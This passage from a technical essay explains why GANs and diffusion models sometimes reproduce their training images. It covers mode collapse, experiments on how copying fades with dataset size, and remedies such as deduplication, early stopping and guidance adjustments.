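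A network trained only on real images could learn to call everything real, and Bai and colleagues do not explain how the entrants prevented that. The four premises explain the rest of the design. The first stage puts the score's peaks on the training images, and freezing the discriminator keeps them there. The one-hot inputs avoid the difficulty that Nagarajan and colleagues identified, because the generator has to be right only on a short list of inputs, not on a continuous space of noise. Entrants also tuned their settings to keep the generator from repeatedly producing the same few dogs.

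The memorization GAN scored among the best submissions. After a long debate over whether it was legitimate, the organizers banned it. It clearly demonstrates that a generator can recover training images through a discriminator's gradients alone. But it provides little evidence about ordinary training, in which the discriminator also learns from generated images and keeps changing.

The organizers thought that ordinary training had a milder form of the same problem. Among 500 submissions that broke no rules, image quality and closeness to the training images had a correlation above 0.95. They measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of features that an image classifier extracts from real and generated pictures. A lower FID is better. This correlation is weak evidence of copying, because a bad dog picture is far from all real dog pictures, and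 any improvement brings it closer to the training set. The organizers' better argument is that the correlation stayed high among the top 100 submissions, whose quality people could barely tell apart.

### Mode collapse

The discriminator in a basic GAN scores images one at a time, so a picture of a calico cat gets the same score whether the rest of the batch contains pictures of other cats or 63 copies of the same picture.

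Suppose real cat pictures are half tabbies and half calicos, and the generator currently makes 90% tabbies. The optimal discriminator gives tabbies $0.5/1.4\approx0.36$ and calicos $0.5/0.6\approx0.83$. Calicos score higher because the generator makes too few of them. If the discriminator now stays fixed for many generator steps, the generator overshoots, because making only calicos averages 0.83 while an even mixture averages only 0.60. After the next discriminator update, calicos score 0.33 and tabbies score 1, and the generator can swing all the way back. It never copies a training image during this cycle. Goodfellow and colleagues warned in 2014 that training the generator too far between discriminator updates may lead it to map too many noise vectors to the same output, a failure they called "the Helvetica scenario".

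Another explanation starts from the loss. Gui, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks*, show that when the generator raises $\log D$ against an optimal discriminator, it is in effect lowering $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)-2\,\mathrm{JS}(p,q)$. They call the two terms contradictory, since the second rewards distance from the data. The terms combine, however, into a single divergence that is zero only at a perfect match:

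$$2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,\Big\|\,p\right)$$

This divergence penalizes the two kinds of error very unequally. A generator that never makes a calico has a loss of 0.26. A generator that makes both cats equally often, but whose outputs are 10% unrecognizable smudges, has a loss of 0.98 if such smudges make up one in a million real pictures. Gui and colleagues conclude that the generator will tend to produce repeated but safe outputs. This can only partly explain the collapse, because a flexible enough generator can avoid both errors, as with reverse KL, and the overshooting generator collapses even though it is flexible enough.

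Even a generator that wins the game outright may lack variety. Arora and colleagues proved that a discriminator with $N$ parameters can't reliably tell the real distribution from a random sample of $m$ real images, repeated forever, once $m$ is about

$$\frac{N\log(N/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

up to constants. Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest advantage that any such discriminator could have. For a single fixed discriminator, the average score over a large sample is close to the average over the whole distribution. A network with $N$ parameters can express only a limited number of meaningfully different scoring functions, so a sample of this size is large enough to deceive all of them at once. Giving the discriminator more real images doesn't help, because its limit is its size. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, still presents a version of this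 result, and adds that such theorems say nothing about features of the data that the discriminators can't represent.

This result is weaker than it sounds because the number of images it allows is so large. For a discriminator with a million parameters and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the formula gives 100 million images even without the logarithm, which raises the number further. Nobody would notice that such a generator had limited variety. The theorem proves that fooling a discriminator doesn't guarantee diversity, but it doesn't explain why a GAN would keep producing the same image. The better evidence for such repetition is empirical. It includes a follow-up by Arora and Zhang, who looked for repeats among generated images and concluded that GANs learn distributions with far fewer distinct outputs than the real ones.

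Yang and E see an advantage in the same weakness, because a discriminator that can't tell the training sample from the full distribution also can't quickly push the generator toward that sample. Their simplified GAN therefore passes near the true distribution before it memorizes. A small discriminator delays copying but fails to penalize missing variety, and a large one does the reverse.

### How much ordinary GANs copy

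In 2021 the common view was that GANs don't memorize under normal training. Feng, Guo and colleagues (2022) challenged this view in *When do GANs replicate?* They trained two leading GANs, BigGAN and StyleGAN2, with their standard procedures on random subsets of three image collections: celebrity faces (200 to 8,000 images), bedrooms (200 to 30,000) and flowers (1,000 to 8,189). They then generated 1,024 images from each trained model and found the training image nearest to each by pixel distance. They counted an image as a replica if that distance fell below a threshold that agreed with human judgment. Pixel distance misses altered copies, so this is a strict test, suitable for showing that copying does occur.

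On small subsets, the GANs produced almost exact copies, and copying declined steadily as the datasets grew. The researchers fitted a power law to the number of images, which falls more slowly in the tail than an exponential curve. They describe the decline as exponential, which is true for their measure of the data's complexity. The power law fitted all six combinations of GAN and dataset well, but it was much less reliable for calculating how many images a developer needs. For BigGAN on bedrooms, the estimate was off by millions of images.

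People also rated the quality of 100 images per model. In three of the six combinations, quality was high on the smallest subsets, where the GAN was copying, fell on intermediate ones, and rose again on larger ones. The intermediate subsets had too many images for the GAN to memorize but too few for it to learn from. A developer who looks only at quality could mistake copying on a small subset for success.

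A small dataset doesn't always lead to copying. *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) found that, on artificial data drawn from three bell curves in 1,024 dimensions, outputs were farther from the training set when the set was smaller. Karras, Aittala and colleagues describe a likely reason in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2020). With too little data, the discriminator overfits and training typically diverges, so the generator gets worse instead of converging on the training images.

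Large datasets don't fully prevent overfitting either. The LessWrong post *GAN Discriminators Don't Generalize?* cites a test in the original BigGAN paper, which used ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. BigGAN's discriminator correctly classified more than 98% of the training images as real, but did no better than chance on real photographs it hadn't seen. A commenter on the post found this hard to reconcile with the usual explanation that the discriminator learns what makes images realistic.

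BigGAN's discriminator clearly scored its training images above other real images, which is consistent with the premise that the judge's score peaks at the training examples. But high scores at those images aren't enough to produce copies. The score must also slope upward toward them to guide the generator there, and the work of Karras and colleagues suggests that an overfitted discriminator often stops providing a useful slope.

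A GAN can reproduce the identity of someone in its training set without reproducing a training image. *This Person (Probably) Exists* (Webster, Rabin and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack that finds such faces among a GAN's outputs. The attack worked on several face datasets and several GAN training methods. Even in a diverse dataset, a person who appears too often can be exposed.

### Remedies and what they cost

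The direct remedy for mode collapse is to show the discriminator more than one image at a time. Salimans and colleagues introduced the best-known version, minibatch discrimination, in 2016. The discriminator computes a list of features for each image in a batch, which is either all real or all generated. It measures how close each image's features are to those of every other image in the batch, and adds the result to that image's features before scoring it. If the generator makes 64 nearly identical dogs, they are much closer to each other than real images usually are, so they all score badly and the gradient pushes the generator to make them more different.

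Minibatch discrimination adds little computation, since a batch of 64 has only 2,016 pairs to compare. But a batch is a small sample. If a kind of image makes up 1% of the data, more than half of real batches of 64 contain none, so its absence from a generated batch is weak evidence that the batch is fake. Minibatch discrimination also does nothing to prevent copying, because 64 different training images look as varied as real data. Arora and colleagues tried to increase variety with a mixture of five generators and five discriminators. It scored 7.72 on a common measure of quality and variety, against 7.34 for a single GAN with about as many parameters.

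Augmentation is meant to reduce overfitting in the discriminator. Adding rotated or recoloured pictures to the training set doesn't work well, because the generator learns to produce rotated and recoloured pictures. Karras and colleagues avoided this by transforming every image the discriminator sees, both real and generated, including when they train the generator. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), a survey, describes a series of 18 transformations, each applied with probability $r$. The program raises $r$ when the discriminator shows signs of overfitting and lowers it otherwise.

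The generator can still learn to make upright pictures, as long as the transformations preserve evidence of the original orientation. Suppose the program rotates 80% of images to one of four orientations, chosen at random and including upright. If the originals are all upright, 40% of the results will be upright and 20% will be in each of the other three orientations. A generator that made sideways pictures would produce different proportions, which the discriminator could detect. If the program rotated every image at random, all four orientations would be equally common, and the discriminator couldn't detect that the generator's pictures were sideways.

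With this method, Karras and colleagues got good results from a few thousand images, often matching StyleGAN2 trained on ten times as many. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 tiny training photographs, they lowered the best reported FID from 5.59 to 2.42. Later variants change what the discriminator is given in other ways. *Deceive D* (2021) labels some generated images as real to lower the discriminator's confidence. *Adversarial Semantic Augmentation for Training Generative Adversarial Networks under Limited Data* (2025) varies the features that a network extracts from images, rather than varying the images themselves.

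However, better training can come with more copying. *Reducing Training Sample Memorization in GANs by Training with Memorization Rejection* (Bai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) compared three GANs on CIFAR-10, using a test by Meehan and colleagues that checks generated images against real images not used in training. A BigGAN with augmentation had the best image quality and copied the most. Perhaps a more stable discriminator lets the generator get closer to the training data. Three models on one dataset are not enough to settle that, but they do show that a generator can still copy after the discriminator's overfitting has been fixed.

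Their own remedy, memorization rejection, acts on the generator. Each time the generator is due for an update, the program takes these steps:

1. It generates an image and uses an image classifier to extract its features.
2. It finds the training image with the most similar features and measures the distance.
3. If the distance is below a threshold, it discards the generated image and tries again with new noise.
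4. Otherwise it uses the image to update the generator.

The discriminator still trains on all generated images, and no images are filtered out after training. The method only stops rewarding the generator for moving near-copies closer to the training images; it doesn't push them away. The researchers compare this to stopping early on the parts of the data that the generator has already learned, which is useful because a GAN learns some parts sooner than others. On CIFAR-10, BigGAN copied cars and ships more than birds and frogs, which were harder to learn.

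For BigGAN, thresholds up to 0.13 reduced copying with almost no loss of quality. At 0.16 quality fell, and slight copying remained. The average distance between a training image and its nearest neighbour was 0.15, which the researchers recommend as a first guess for the threshold. All three GANs improved, and they also improved by measures of similarity that weren't used in training, so the gains weren't specific to the training measure. The search for nearest neighbours roughly doubled the training time. This is a more convincing remedy for copying than augmentation, but it can protect only against similarity that the classifier's features capture. For example, a generated face with the identity of someone in the training set but a new pose could well go undetected.

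Developers still use discriminators to speed up diffusion models. A diffusion model may need dozens of denoising steps per image, but developers can train a faster version that needs only one or a few, using a discriminator to keep its images sharp. The faster version usually starts from the diffusion model's parameters, so it doesn't learn about the data only through the discriminator, which Goodfellow and colleagues saw as a protection against copying. It may therefore inherit any training images that the diffusion model has memorized.

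## When diffusion models reproduce their training images

A diffusion model's denoiser learns directly from the training images, unlike a GAN's generator. This makes the copying argument easier to check, because a few lines of algebra give the output of a perfect denoiser for any finite training set. Such a denoiser can only generate copies of the training images. Trained denoisers mostly generate new images, so this ability must come from their imperfections.

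### Noising, denoising and sampling

Let $x$ be a clean image, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel, $y$ the noisy image and $m(y,\sigma)$ the denoiser's estimate of the clean one. Training lowers the average squared error

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert m(x+\sigma z,\sigma)-x\rVert^2$$

where $z$ is standard Gaussian noise and the average covers all training images, noise draws and noise levels. The mean minimizes a squared error, which is why the ideal denoiser returns an average of the possible clean images, weighted by their probabilities given $y$.

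Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, use an old statistical identity to connect this average to typicality:

$$\nabla\log p_\sigma(y)=\frac{m(y,\sigma)-y}{\sigma^2}$$

where $p_\sigma$ is the density of noisy images. The left side is the direction in which the logarithm of that density rises fastest. The difference between the denoiser's estimate and the noisy image therefore points toward more typical images, although the network never calculates a density.

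Sampling starts at a high noise level $\sigma$ and lowers it in steps. Without added randomness, each step moves the image toward the denoiser's current estimate by the same fraction that it lowers $\sigma$, so halving $\sigma$ moves the image halfway to that estimate.

### Why a perfect denoiser can only copy

Suppose the training set contains $N$ images, $x_1$ to $x_N$, all equally probable. The noisy versions of $x_i$ form a bell curve of width $\sigma$ centred on $x_i$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that $x_i$ lies behind a given $y$ is proportional to the height of that curve at $y$. The ideal denoiser is therefore

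$$m(y,\sigma)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,x_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\exp\left(-\lVert y-x_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2\right)}{\sum_{j}\exp\left(-\lVert y-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2\right)}$$

This is an average of the training images in which the ones closest to the noisy input count most.

If a training set contains just two numbers, −1 and +1, and the noisy value is 0.2, then at a noise level of 1 their weights are 0.401 and 0.599, and the denoiser returns 0.197. The noise is so large that either number could easily have produced the input. At a noise level of 0.2, +1 gets 99.995% of the weight, and the denoiser returns 0.9999. If sampling starts at 0.2 with a noise level of 1 and halves the noise each time, the value moves to 0.199, 0.430, 0.715 and 0.857, and ends at 1.

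*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) describes this as a feedback loop. As the sample gets closer to a training image, that image's weight rises, which pulls the sample closer still. Sampling with the perfect denoiser exactly reverses the noising, so every output is a copy, but over many runs each training image appears equally often and no variety is lost.

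The density behind this denoiser is the simple model with a bell curve on every training example. An optimizer could hardly find the narrow peaks of these curves. Sampling avoids this difficulty by starting with curves so wide that they merge into one hill, then narrowing them as it proceeds. With a perfect denoiser, the generator therefore reliably reaches the peaks, which lie on the training images.

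### How copying fades as the training set grows

Kadkhodaie and colleagues tested whether real networks behave like this. They filtered duplicates out of a collection of small celebrity portraits and split it into two sets with no image in common. They trained one denoiser on each set, then generated images with both denoisers from the same starting noise. The two networks would produce different faces if they had stored their training images, and matching faces if they had learned what faces are like in general.

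When each training set held 1 to 100 portraits, both networks produced near-copies of them. With 1,000, the outputs resembled particular training portraits but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly the same new face, which resembled nothing in either training set, and they restored portraits outside their training sets and those in them equally well.

This is strong evidence that, with enough data, the output hardly depends on which particular images the network trained on. It doesn't prove that the network has learned the true distribution of faces, since two networks of the same design could make the same mistakes. Kadkhodaie and colleagues looked for such shared biases and found that the networks remove noise using wave-like patterns that follow an image's contours. These patterns suit photographs, but the networks used similar ones even on artificial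 images for which they weren't the best choice. A denoiser's design therefore partly determines what it generates between its training examples.

Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, saw the same change. Their models copied whole portraits when trained on 300 or 3,000 of them. With 30,000, the closest matches were very similar but not identical.

### When copying begins during training

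Dataset size also determines how long a model can train before it starts to copy. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained networks with 4 million parameters on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale portraits. They counted an output as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. Image quality stopped improving after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of dataset size, while copies began to appear after about 300 steps per training image. With 10,000 portraits, the model would therefore produce good, new images from about 100,000 to about 3 million steps. With fewer than about 330 portraits, copying would start before the images were good.

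Larger sets still delayed copying by the same proportion when the researchers used the whole set at every training step, so that each image came up equally often whatever the set's size. The delay therefore isn't just a result of the network encountering each image less often. The researchers favour the explanation that networks learn smooth functions first, and the perfect denoiser is not smooth at low noise. In the two-number example at a noise level of 0.2, its output jumps from −0.99 to 0.99 as the input moves from −0.1 to 0.1. A network takes a long time to learn such jumps, and in the meantime it generates from a smoother version.

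In much larger networks, too, copying began at a time proportional to the amount of training data. Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, trained models with about 500 million parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 tiny photographs from CIFAR-10. By the end of training, copies made up 1% of the outputs for the largest set and 100% for smaller ones. When they stopped training on the largest set just before copying began, the model produced no copies and had its best FID, 5.4. In diffusion models that generate text, the time at which copying began was also proportional to the amount of training data. Yang and E's simplified GAN also came close to the true distribution before it memorized its training data.

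A bigger network doesn't necessarily make this window smaller. Bonnaire and colleagues found that wider networks produced good images sooner and began to copy sooner, by the same factor. The smallest dataset that allowed good images without copies therefore stayed about the same for networks of 1 million to 16 million parameters, which is a narrow range by current standards.

If the dataset is too large for the network to store, copying never becomes dominant, however long training lasts. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, tried to predict the model size at which copying begins. They used artificial data from a mixture of bell curves, so they knew the correct denoiser and could compare its training loss with that of a denoiser that stores as many training examples as the model has room for. A small model can store only a few examples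 and restores the rest badly, so storing gives the higher loss until the model is large enough. The size at which the two losses are equal closely predicted the size at which trained models began to copy. Developers can't calculate this size for a photograph generator, because nobody knows the correct denoiser for photographs.

### New images from old patches

A network's architecture can also keep it from becoming the perfect denoiser. Many denoisers are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters across the whole image. The estimate for each pixel depends only on a patch around it, and the network has little information about where in the image the patch lies. Kamb and Ganguli derived the best denoiser that obeys these two limits. It still takes a weighted average, but separately for each pixel, by comparing the pixel's surroundings with every patch of every training image.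 Distant parts of the picture can therefore match patches from different training images, forming a mosaic.

Their simplest example has a training set of one all-black and one all-white image. The perfect denoiser can generate only those two. With patches of three by three pixels, the limited denoiser can generate any black-and-white image in which each pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it, which allows broad stripes but not isolated dots. The number of such images grows exponentially with the size of the picture.

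Kamb and Ganguli measured the patch size that trained networks used at each noise level. With those sizes, the formula predicted what small convolutional networks would generate from a given draw of noise, with a median $r^2$ of about 0.9 or higher. It also predicted errors such as trousers with three legs, which occur because each patch is less than about five pixels wide late in denoising, so the network generates each leg independently of the others.

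Larger generators also use attention, which lets distant parts of an image affect each other. For one such network, the mosaic's median $r^2$ was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the perfect denoiser. The mosaic therefore describes small convolutional models very well, but only partly describes the larger models that people use.

A mosaic of tiny patches isn't a near-copy of any training image, but Somepalli and colleagues count an image as replicated content if it contains an object that appears identically in a training image, apart from minor changes. They found cases of Stable Diffusion combining foregrounds and backgrounds from different sources.

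### The noise levels that decide

The middle of the denoising process mostly determines whether a diffusion model copies a training image or generates a new one. Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, trained one network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and another on all 50,000. They then generated images with one network, switching to the other for part of the process. The table gives the share of 256 outputs that were copies.

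| Noise levels handled by the other network | Mainly the 1,000-image network | Mainly the 50,000-image network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 0% |
| High (above 8.4) | 93.0% | 0% |
| Middle (0.14 to 8.4) | 0% | 92.2% |
| Low (below 0.14) | 91.0% | 0% |

At high noise, even the perfect denoiser gives many training images similar weights and returns something close to their average. At low noise, it returns the nearest training image, but a trained network doesn't learn to do this everywhere, because its training inputs at these levels all lie very close to the training images. Elsewhere, its design determines its output. The risk of copying comes from intermediate noise levels, where one training image already has nearly all the weight and the noise spreads the training inputs widely enough to cover the inputs the network receives during sampling.

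This seems to conflict with the theory of Favero and colleagues, who place memorization at low noise. The disagreement may be partly about what "low" means. Favero and colleagues mean noise much smaller than the distances between training images. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the perfect denoiser already gives about 95% of the weight to one image at a noise level of 2.25, which is well inside the range Dodson and colleagues call the middle.

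### Leaning toward the training data

A model can favour its training images without copying them. Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, trained 15 models on separate sets of 1,024 small greyscale portraits and compared the images they generated from the same noise. The outputs became more alike early in training but started to diverge well before the error on new portraits reached its minimum. By then, some generated faces had features close to those of the nearest training portrait, though fewer than one output in 1,000 counted as a copy at any point in training.

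The researchers think networks first learn coarse structure, which they would learn from any sample of faces, and then finer features that depend more on the particular portraits. Learning the finer features still improves performance on new faces, so the error keeps falling while the bias grows. Favero and colleagues had reported that two such models stay nearly identical until copying begins. However, they dated the start of copying to when the errors on training and new images separate, which can happen while both errors are still falling.

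Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, call the different treatment of training and unseen images "structural memorization". They measured how much worse denoisers restore unseen images than training images at the same noise level. The gap grew with longer training, larger models and smaller datasets, and was widest at middle noise levels. Longer training also moved the network's estimates partway through generation closer to training images than to unseen ones, although their similarity to unseen images didn't fall. It isn't yet known whether this bias toward training images leads to copying or leaks private information.

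To explain the gap, they blurred each training point in a toy model by a fixed amount that represents the network's error. In the two-number example, when the noisy value and the noise level are both 0.2, a denoiser with a blur of 1 returns about 0.2, while the perfect denoiser returns almost exactly 1. With the blur, sampling can end between the stored points. As the error shrinks, samples are again pulled toward individual points.

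Kaiser and Kollmann also retrained a model with CIFAR-10 divided into more and more classes, and the gap widened as the number of classes grew. With more classes, each label covers fewer images, and a caption can cover just one. Their toy model predicts that stronger guidance toward the label also widens the gap.

### Copying in large models

Large image generators rarely copy their training images because they train on so much data, but researchers have found copies by looking for them. Nasr and colleagues took the captions of many training images, generated 500 images from each caption, and flagged cases where at least ten were nearly identical, since different noise should give different pictures. They tested Stable Diffusion, with 890 million parameters, and Google's Imagen, with 2 billion. For comparison, they trained 16 small models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and generated about a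 million images without captions.

| Model | Where Nasr and colleagues searched | Training images recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 350,000 most duplicated images | 109 |
| Stable Diffusion | 10,000 most unusual images | 0 |
| Imagen | 1,000 most duplicated images | 23 |
| Imagen | 500 most unusual images | 3 |
| Small CIFAR-10 models | all 50,000 images | 1,280 |

To search for Stable Diffusion's most duplicated training images, the researchers generated 175 million pictures and recovered an image for about one caption in 3,200. Most of the recovered images appeared at least 100 times in the training data, and 58% were photographs of a recognizable person. The success rate doesn't measure how often ordinary users get copies, because the researchers chose captions that were likely to produce copies, which raises the rate, and looked only for near-copies of whole images, which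 lowers it. Somepalli and colleagues used a broader standard that counted copied objects, but they compared outputs with only 12 million of Stable Diffusion's more than 2 billion training images, so they probably missed most of the matches.

Duplication makes copying more likely, but the three unusual images recovered from Imagen each appeared in its training set only once. Imagen's developers had reported that overfitting wasn't a problem. An average error over many images can show no sign of overfitting even when the model has stored a few of them almost perfectly.

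Memorization is also far more common than copying. On CIFAR-10, an attack that uses only the denoiser's errors could identify 71% of the training images while wrongly flagging 1% of other images. The diffusion models generated near-copies of only 2.5% of the training images.

Diffusion models copied more than GANs did. In a million CIFAR-10 outputs, a diffusion model reproduced 301 training images, while a StyleGAN variant with the same FID reproduced 150. This fits the idea that learning only through a discriminator gives some protection against copying. The two kinds of model also tend to copy the same images. One comparison found 244 images that both had copied, when chance would have given about 10.

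Attacks have since become more targeted. In *MGE*, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2026) steer generation with a classifier trained to recognize whether an image was in the training set, and report extracting hundreds of training images from pretrained models. This classifier is close to the judge in the copying argument, since its score should be highest at the training images. Ordinary prompting would recover much less than a determined attacker can.

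### Remedies and the premises they break

**Removing duplicates** lowers the peaks at repeated images. If +1 occurs 100 times in the two-number training set and −1 once, the perfect denoiser returns 0.987 instead of 0.197 for an input of 0.2 at a noise level of 1, so the pull toward a duplicated image starts while the noise is still high. Every remaining image still has a peak after deduplication, so the premise about peaks still holds, but more weakly. When Nasr and colleagues removed 5,275 near-duplicates from CIFAR-10, about a tenth of the data, the number of copied images fell modestly, from 1,280 to 986. They expect a larger effect in web-scale datasets, where a few images recur hundreds of times, but finding near-duplicates there takes a lot of computation.

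**Stopping early** ends training before the network has learned the peaks, so the premise about them no longer holds. It saves computation, and in the experiments of Favero and colleagues it also gave the best images. When data are scarce, though, it can limit what the model learns. On an artificial language with several levels of grammar, their model began to memorize moderate-sized training sets when it had learned only the lowest levels, so stopping before memorization meant not learning the higher ones. Early stopping also doesn't remove the subtler bias that Garnier-Brun and colleagues found. It probably protects duplicated images least, since a network is likely to learn them long before the average image.

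**Limiting capacity** prevents the network from representing a peak at every training image, so the generator can't reproduce them all. Imagen copies more than Stable Diffusion, which is consistent with this, but it also trained for longer and on less data, so its size may not be the reason. Smaller networks also need more training to produce good images. If the results of Bonnaire and colleagues hold at larger scales, shrinking a network that could still store its dataset mostly delays both good images and copying.

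**Training on corrupted data** moves the peaks. Kulin Shah and colleagues did this in *Does Generation Require Memorization?* (2025) by training on permanently noisy versions of the images at high noise levels and clean ones only at low levels. If the fixed corruption turns +1 into 0.6, a network that memorizes at the high levels is drawn toward 0.6, and the low levels have to supply a plausible clean value. Heavier corruption loses more information, hiding what the images have in common as well as what distinguishes them. The network can also still memorize the clean images at the low levels, although the swapping experiment suggests that little copying starts there.

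Dodson and colleagues instead skipped the noise levels that lead to copying during training. The peaks at low noise may remain, but the sampler no longer follows a path to them. On 2,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of cars, leaving out noise levels from 1 to 5 cut copies from 78.8% to 0.7% and improved the FID from 3.72 to 2.35. On 1,024 portraits, the widest gap in noise levels they tried cut copies from 75% to 9%, and varying the gap showed a trade-off between copying and image quality. Nobody has shown that this works for a model the size of Stable Diffusion.

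Unlike these methods, differentially private training guarantees protection for each training image, by limiting how much any one image can change the network and adding noise to each update. But when Nasr and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10, training failed every time, even with a very loose privacy requirement.

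## Steering image generators toward a score

Images sampled from a diffusion model without any steering often leave out part of the prompt, so developers push the model toward images that score well on some measure. Guidance does this while the model generates an image, score distillation optimizes an output against a fixed model, and reward fine-tuning retrains the model. All three can reduce variety, but good evidence links only guidance to copied training images, and stronger guidance doesn't always increase copying.

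### How guidance works

In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021), Dhariwal and Nichol used a separate judge. They added the gradient of an image classifier to each denoising step, so the image also moved toward the requested class. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, did without the classifier. During training they hid the label at random, so one network learned to denoise both with and without it. To generate an image, the program runs the network both ways at every step and combines the two estimates of the clean image:

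$$m_g=m_\varnothing+g\,(m_c-m_\varnothing)$$

Here $m_c$ is the estimate with the prompt, $m_\varnothing$ the estimate without it and $g$ the guidance weight. At $g=0$ the prompt has no effect, at $g=1$ the result is $m_c$, and above 1 the formula extrapolates past $m_c$. Stable Diffusion users often set $g$ to 7.5. If a pixel's estimated brightness is 0.5 without the prompt and 0.6 with it, on a scale from 0 to 1, that weight gives a guided estimate of 1.25, which is brighter than white. This may be why Ho and Salimans saw saturated colours in strongly guided images.

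Guidance aims roughly at a distribution proportional to

$$p(x\mid c)\;p(c\mid x)^{\,g-1}$$

where $p(c\mid x)$ is the probability that image $x$ belongs with prompt $c$. This factor is a judge of typicality that comes from the diffusion model itself. Suppose a clear photograph of a tabby has a 99% probability of being a cat and a photograph of a half-hidden hairless cat has 50%. At $g=7.5$ the tabby gains on the hairless cat by a factor of about 85.

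Ho and Salimans used a model trained on ImageNet to generate 50,000 images at each of many guidance weights. They measured FID, where lower is better, and the Inception Score, which rises when a classifier recognizes the images confidently.

| Guidance weight $g$ | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 1.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 2 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 5 | 21.53 | 421 |

A little guidance improved both scores. More guidance made the images easier to recognize but less like the real collection as a whole, and the samples became visibly less varied. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) measured the variety of Stable Diffusion 1.4's images more directly. Raising the guidance weight from 3.5 to 7.5 lowered recall, the share of real images with a generated image nearby. It also lowered the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct images in a set. Choosing the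 starting noise more carefully raised variety at every weight in that range.

### Guidance and copied training images

Dhariwal and Nichol noted that guidance might make a model reproduce its training images. They looked up the nearest training images for a few samples and found no copies. This was a weak test because copying in large models is rare and occurs mostly with particular prompts.

Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, started from 446 captions already suspected of producing copies. They generated 20 images for each caption, using Stable Diffusion 1.4 at a weight of 7.5. For 135 of the captions, at least one image closely matched the training image.

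Their theory explains how guidance contributes. At the first step, the ideal estimate without the prompt is close to $\mu$, the average of all training images. If the network has tied the caption to one image $x^*$, the estimate with the prompt is already close to $x^*$. The guided estimate is then about

$$\mu+g\,(x^*-\mu)$$

which exaggerates everything that distinguishes $x^*$ from the average image. The next step feeds the result back to the network both with and without the prompt, so even the estimate without the prompt can drift toward $x^*$. Once both estimates equal $x^*$, the formula returns $x^*$ whatever the weight, and the output is a clean copy. The exaggeration doesn't always disappear, however. *Broken Memories* (2026) describes memorized prompts for which guidance takes such large steps that the image comes out badly degraded.

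In *Classifier-Free Guidance inside the Attraction Basin May Cause Memorization*, Jain, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) tested the link between guidance and memorization by switching guidance off for the early steps. For one caption, starting guidance at noise step 779 (counting down from about 1,000) produced the memorized image, while starting it one denoising step later produced a new image. They suggest that early denoising passes through an "attraction basin", a region where guidance pulls almost any starting noise toward the stored image.

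They also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 10,000 images until it copied many of them, then scored each output's similarity to the training images. A score above 0.5 suggests a copy. Delaying guidance lowered the 95th percentile of these scores from 0.65 to 0.29, though FID worsened from 16.8 to 19.8. On 500 captions that Stable Diffusion 1.4 had memorized, they reversed the early guidance instead of switching it off. Average similarity fell from 0.55 to 0.26, but the 95th percentile fell only from 0.93 to 0.87, so the worst cases were probably still copies.

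This is good evidence that early guidance helps turn a memorized image into a copied one. It doesn't show that guidance causes memorization, which happens in training. *Towards Memorization-Free Diffusion Models* (2024) attributes memorization to duplicated images, duplicated captions, and prompts so specific that they act as a key to one image. It proposes extra guidance terms that steer the output away from the matching training image. With these terms, the sampler rewards distance from the training examples, which removes one premise of the copying argument.

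A larger weight can also reduce copying. In *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation*, Pu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a generator of 3D shapes on 50,000 objects and tried six weights from 0 to 10. Copying was low at 0 and 1, but the shapes were also poor. It peaked at 3, then declined. A larger model and one that used class labels instead of text followed the same pattern. For the prompt "table lamp with conical lampshade and cylindrical base", the model nearly reproduced the training lamp at a weight of 3. At 5 and 7, the training shape closest to its output was a slender cylinder with a circular base, as if the model had followed only part of the prompt.

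In Kaiser and Kollmann's toy model, stronger guidance steadily widens the gap between training and unseen images, but that gap doesn't measure how many outputs are copies. *What does guidance do?* (2024) suggests why copying might decline. Very large weights amplify the network's errors until the samples leave the region where real data lie, so they are no longer copies. The peak at 3 was found for shapes, so it doesn't show which weight users of image generators should avoid.

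A model can also follow a prompt more closely without copying more. In *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models*, Joo, Kim and colleagues (2026) changed how much attention the network gives each word. Early in denoising, they spread the attention over neighbouring words so no single word dominated, and they doubled the weight of the whole prompt throughout. On captions that Stable Diffusion 1.4 had memorized, doubling the weight made images fit the prompt better, while their similarity to the training images stayed about the same. Copying stayed low even when they restored the original size of the guidance step, which suggests that the direction of the guidance matters as well as its strength.

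### Optimizing one output

Guidance still draws samples, so different starting noise can lead to different images. Score distillation gives up sampling. Poole and colleagues introduced it in 2022 with DreamFusion, a system that makes 3D objects using a diffusion model of flat images. The program repeats these steps:

1. It renders the object from a random camera position, which gives an image $x$.
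2. It adds noise to $x$ and runs the denoiser with guidance.
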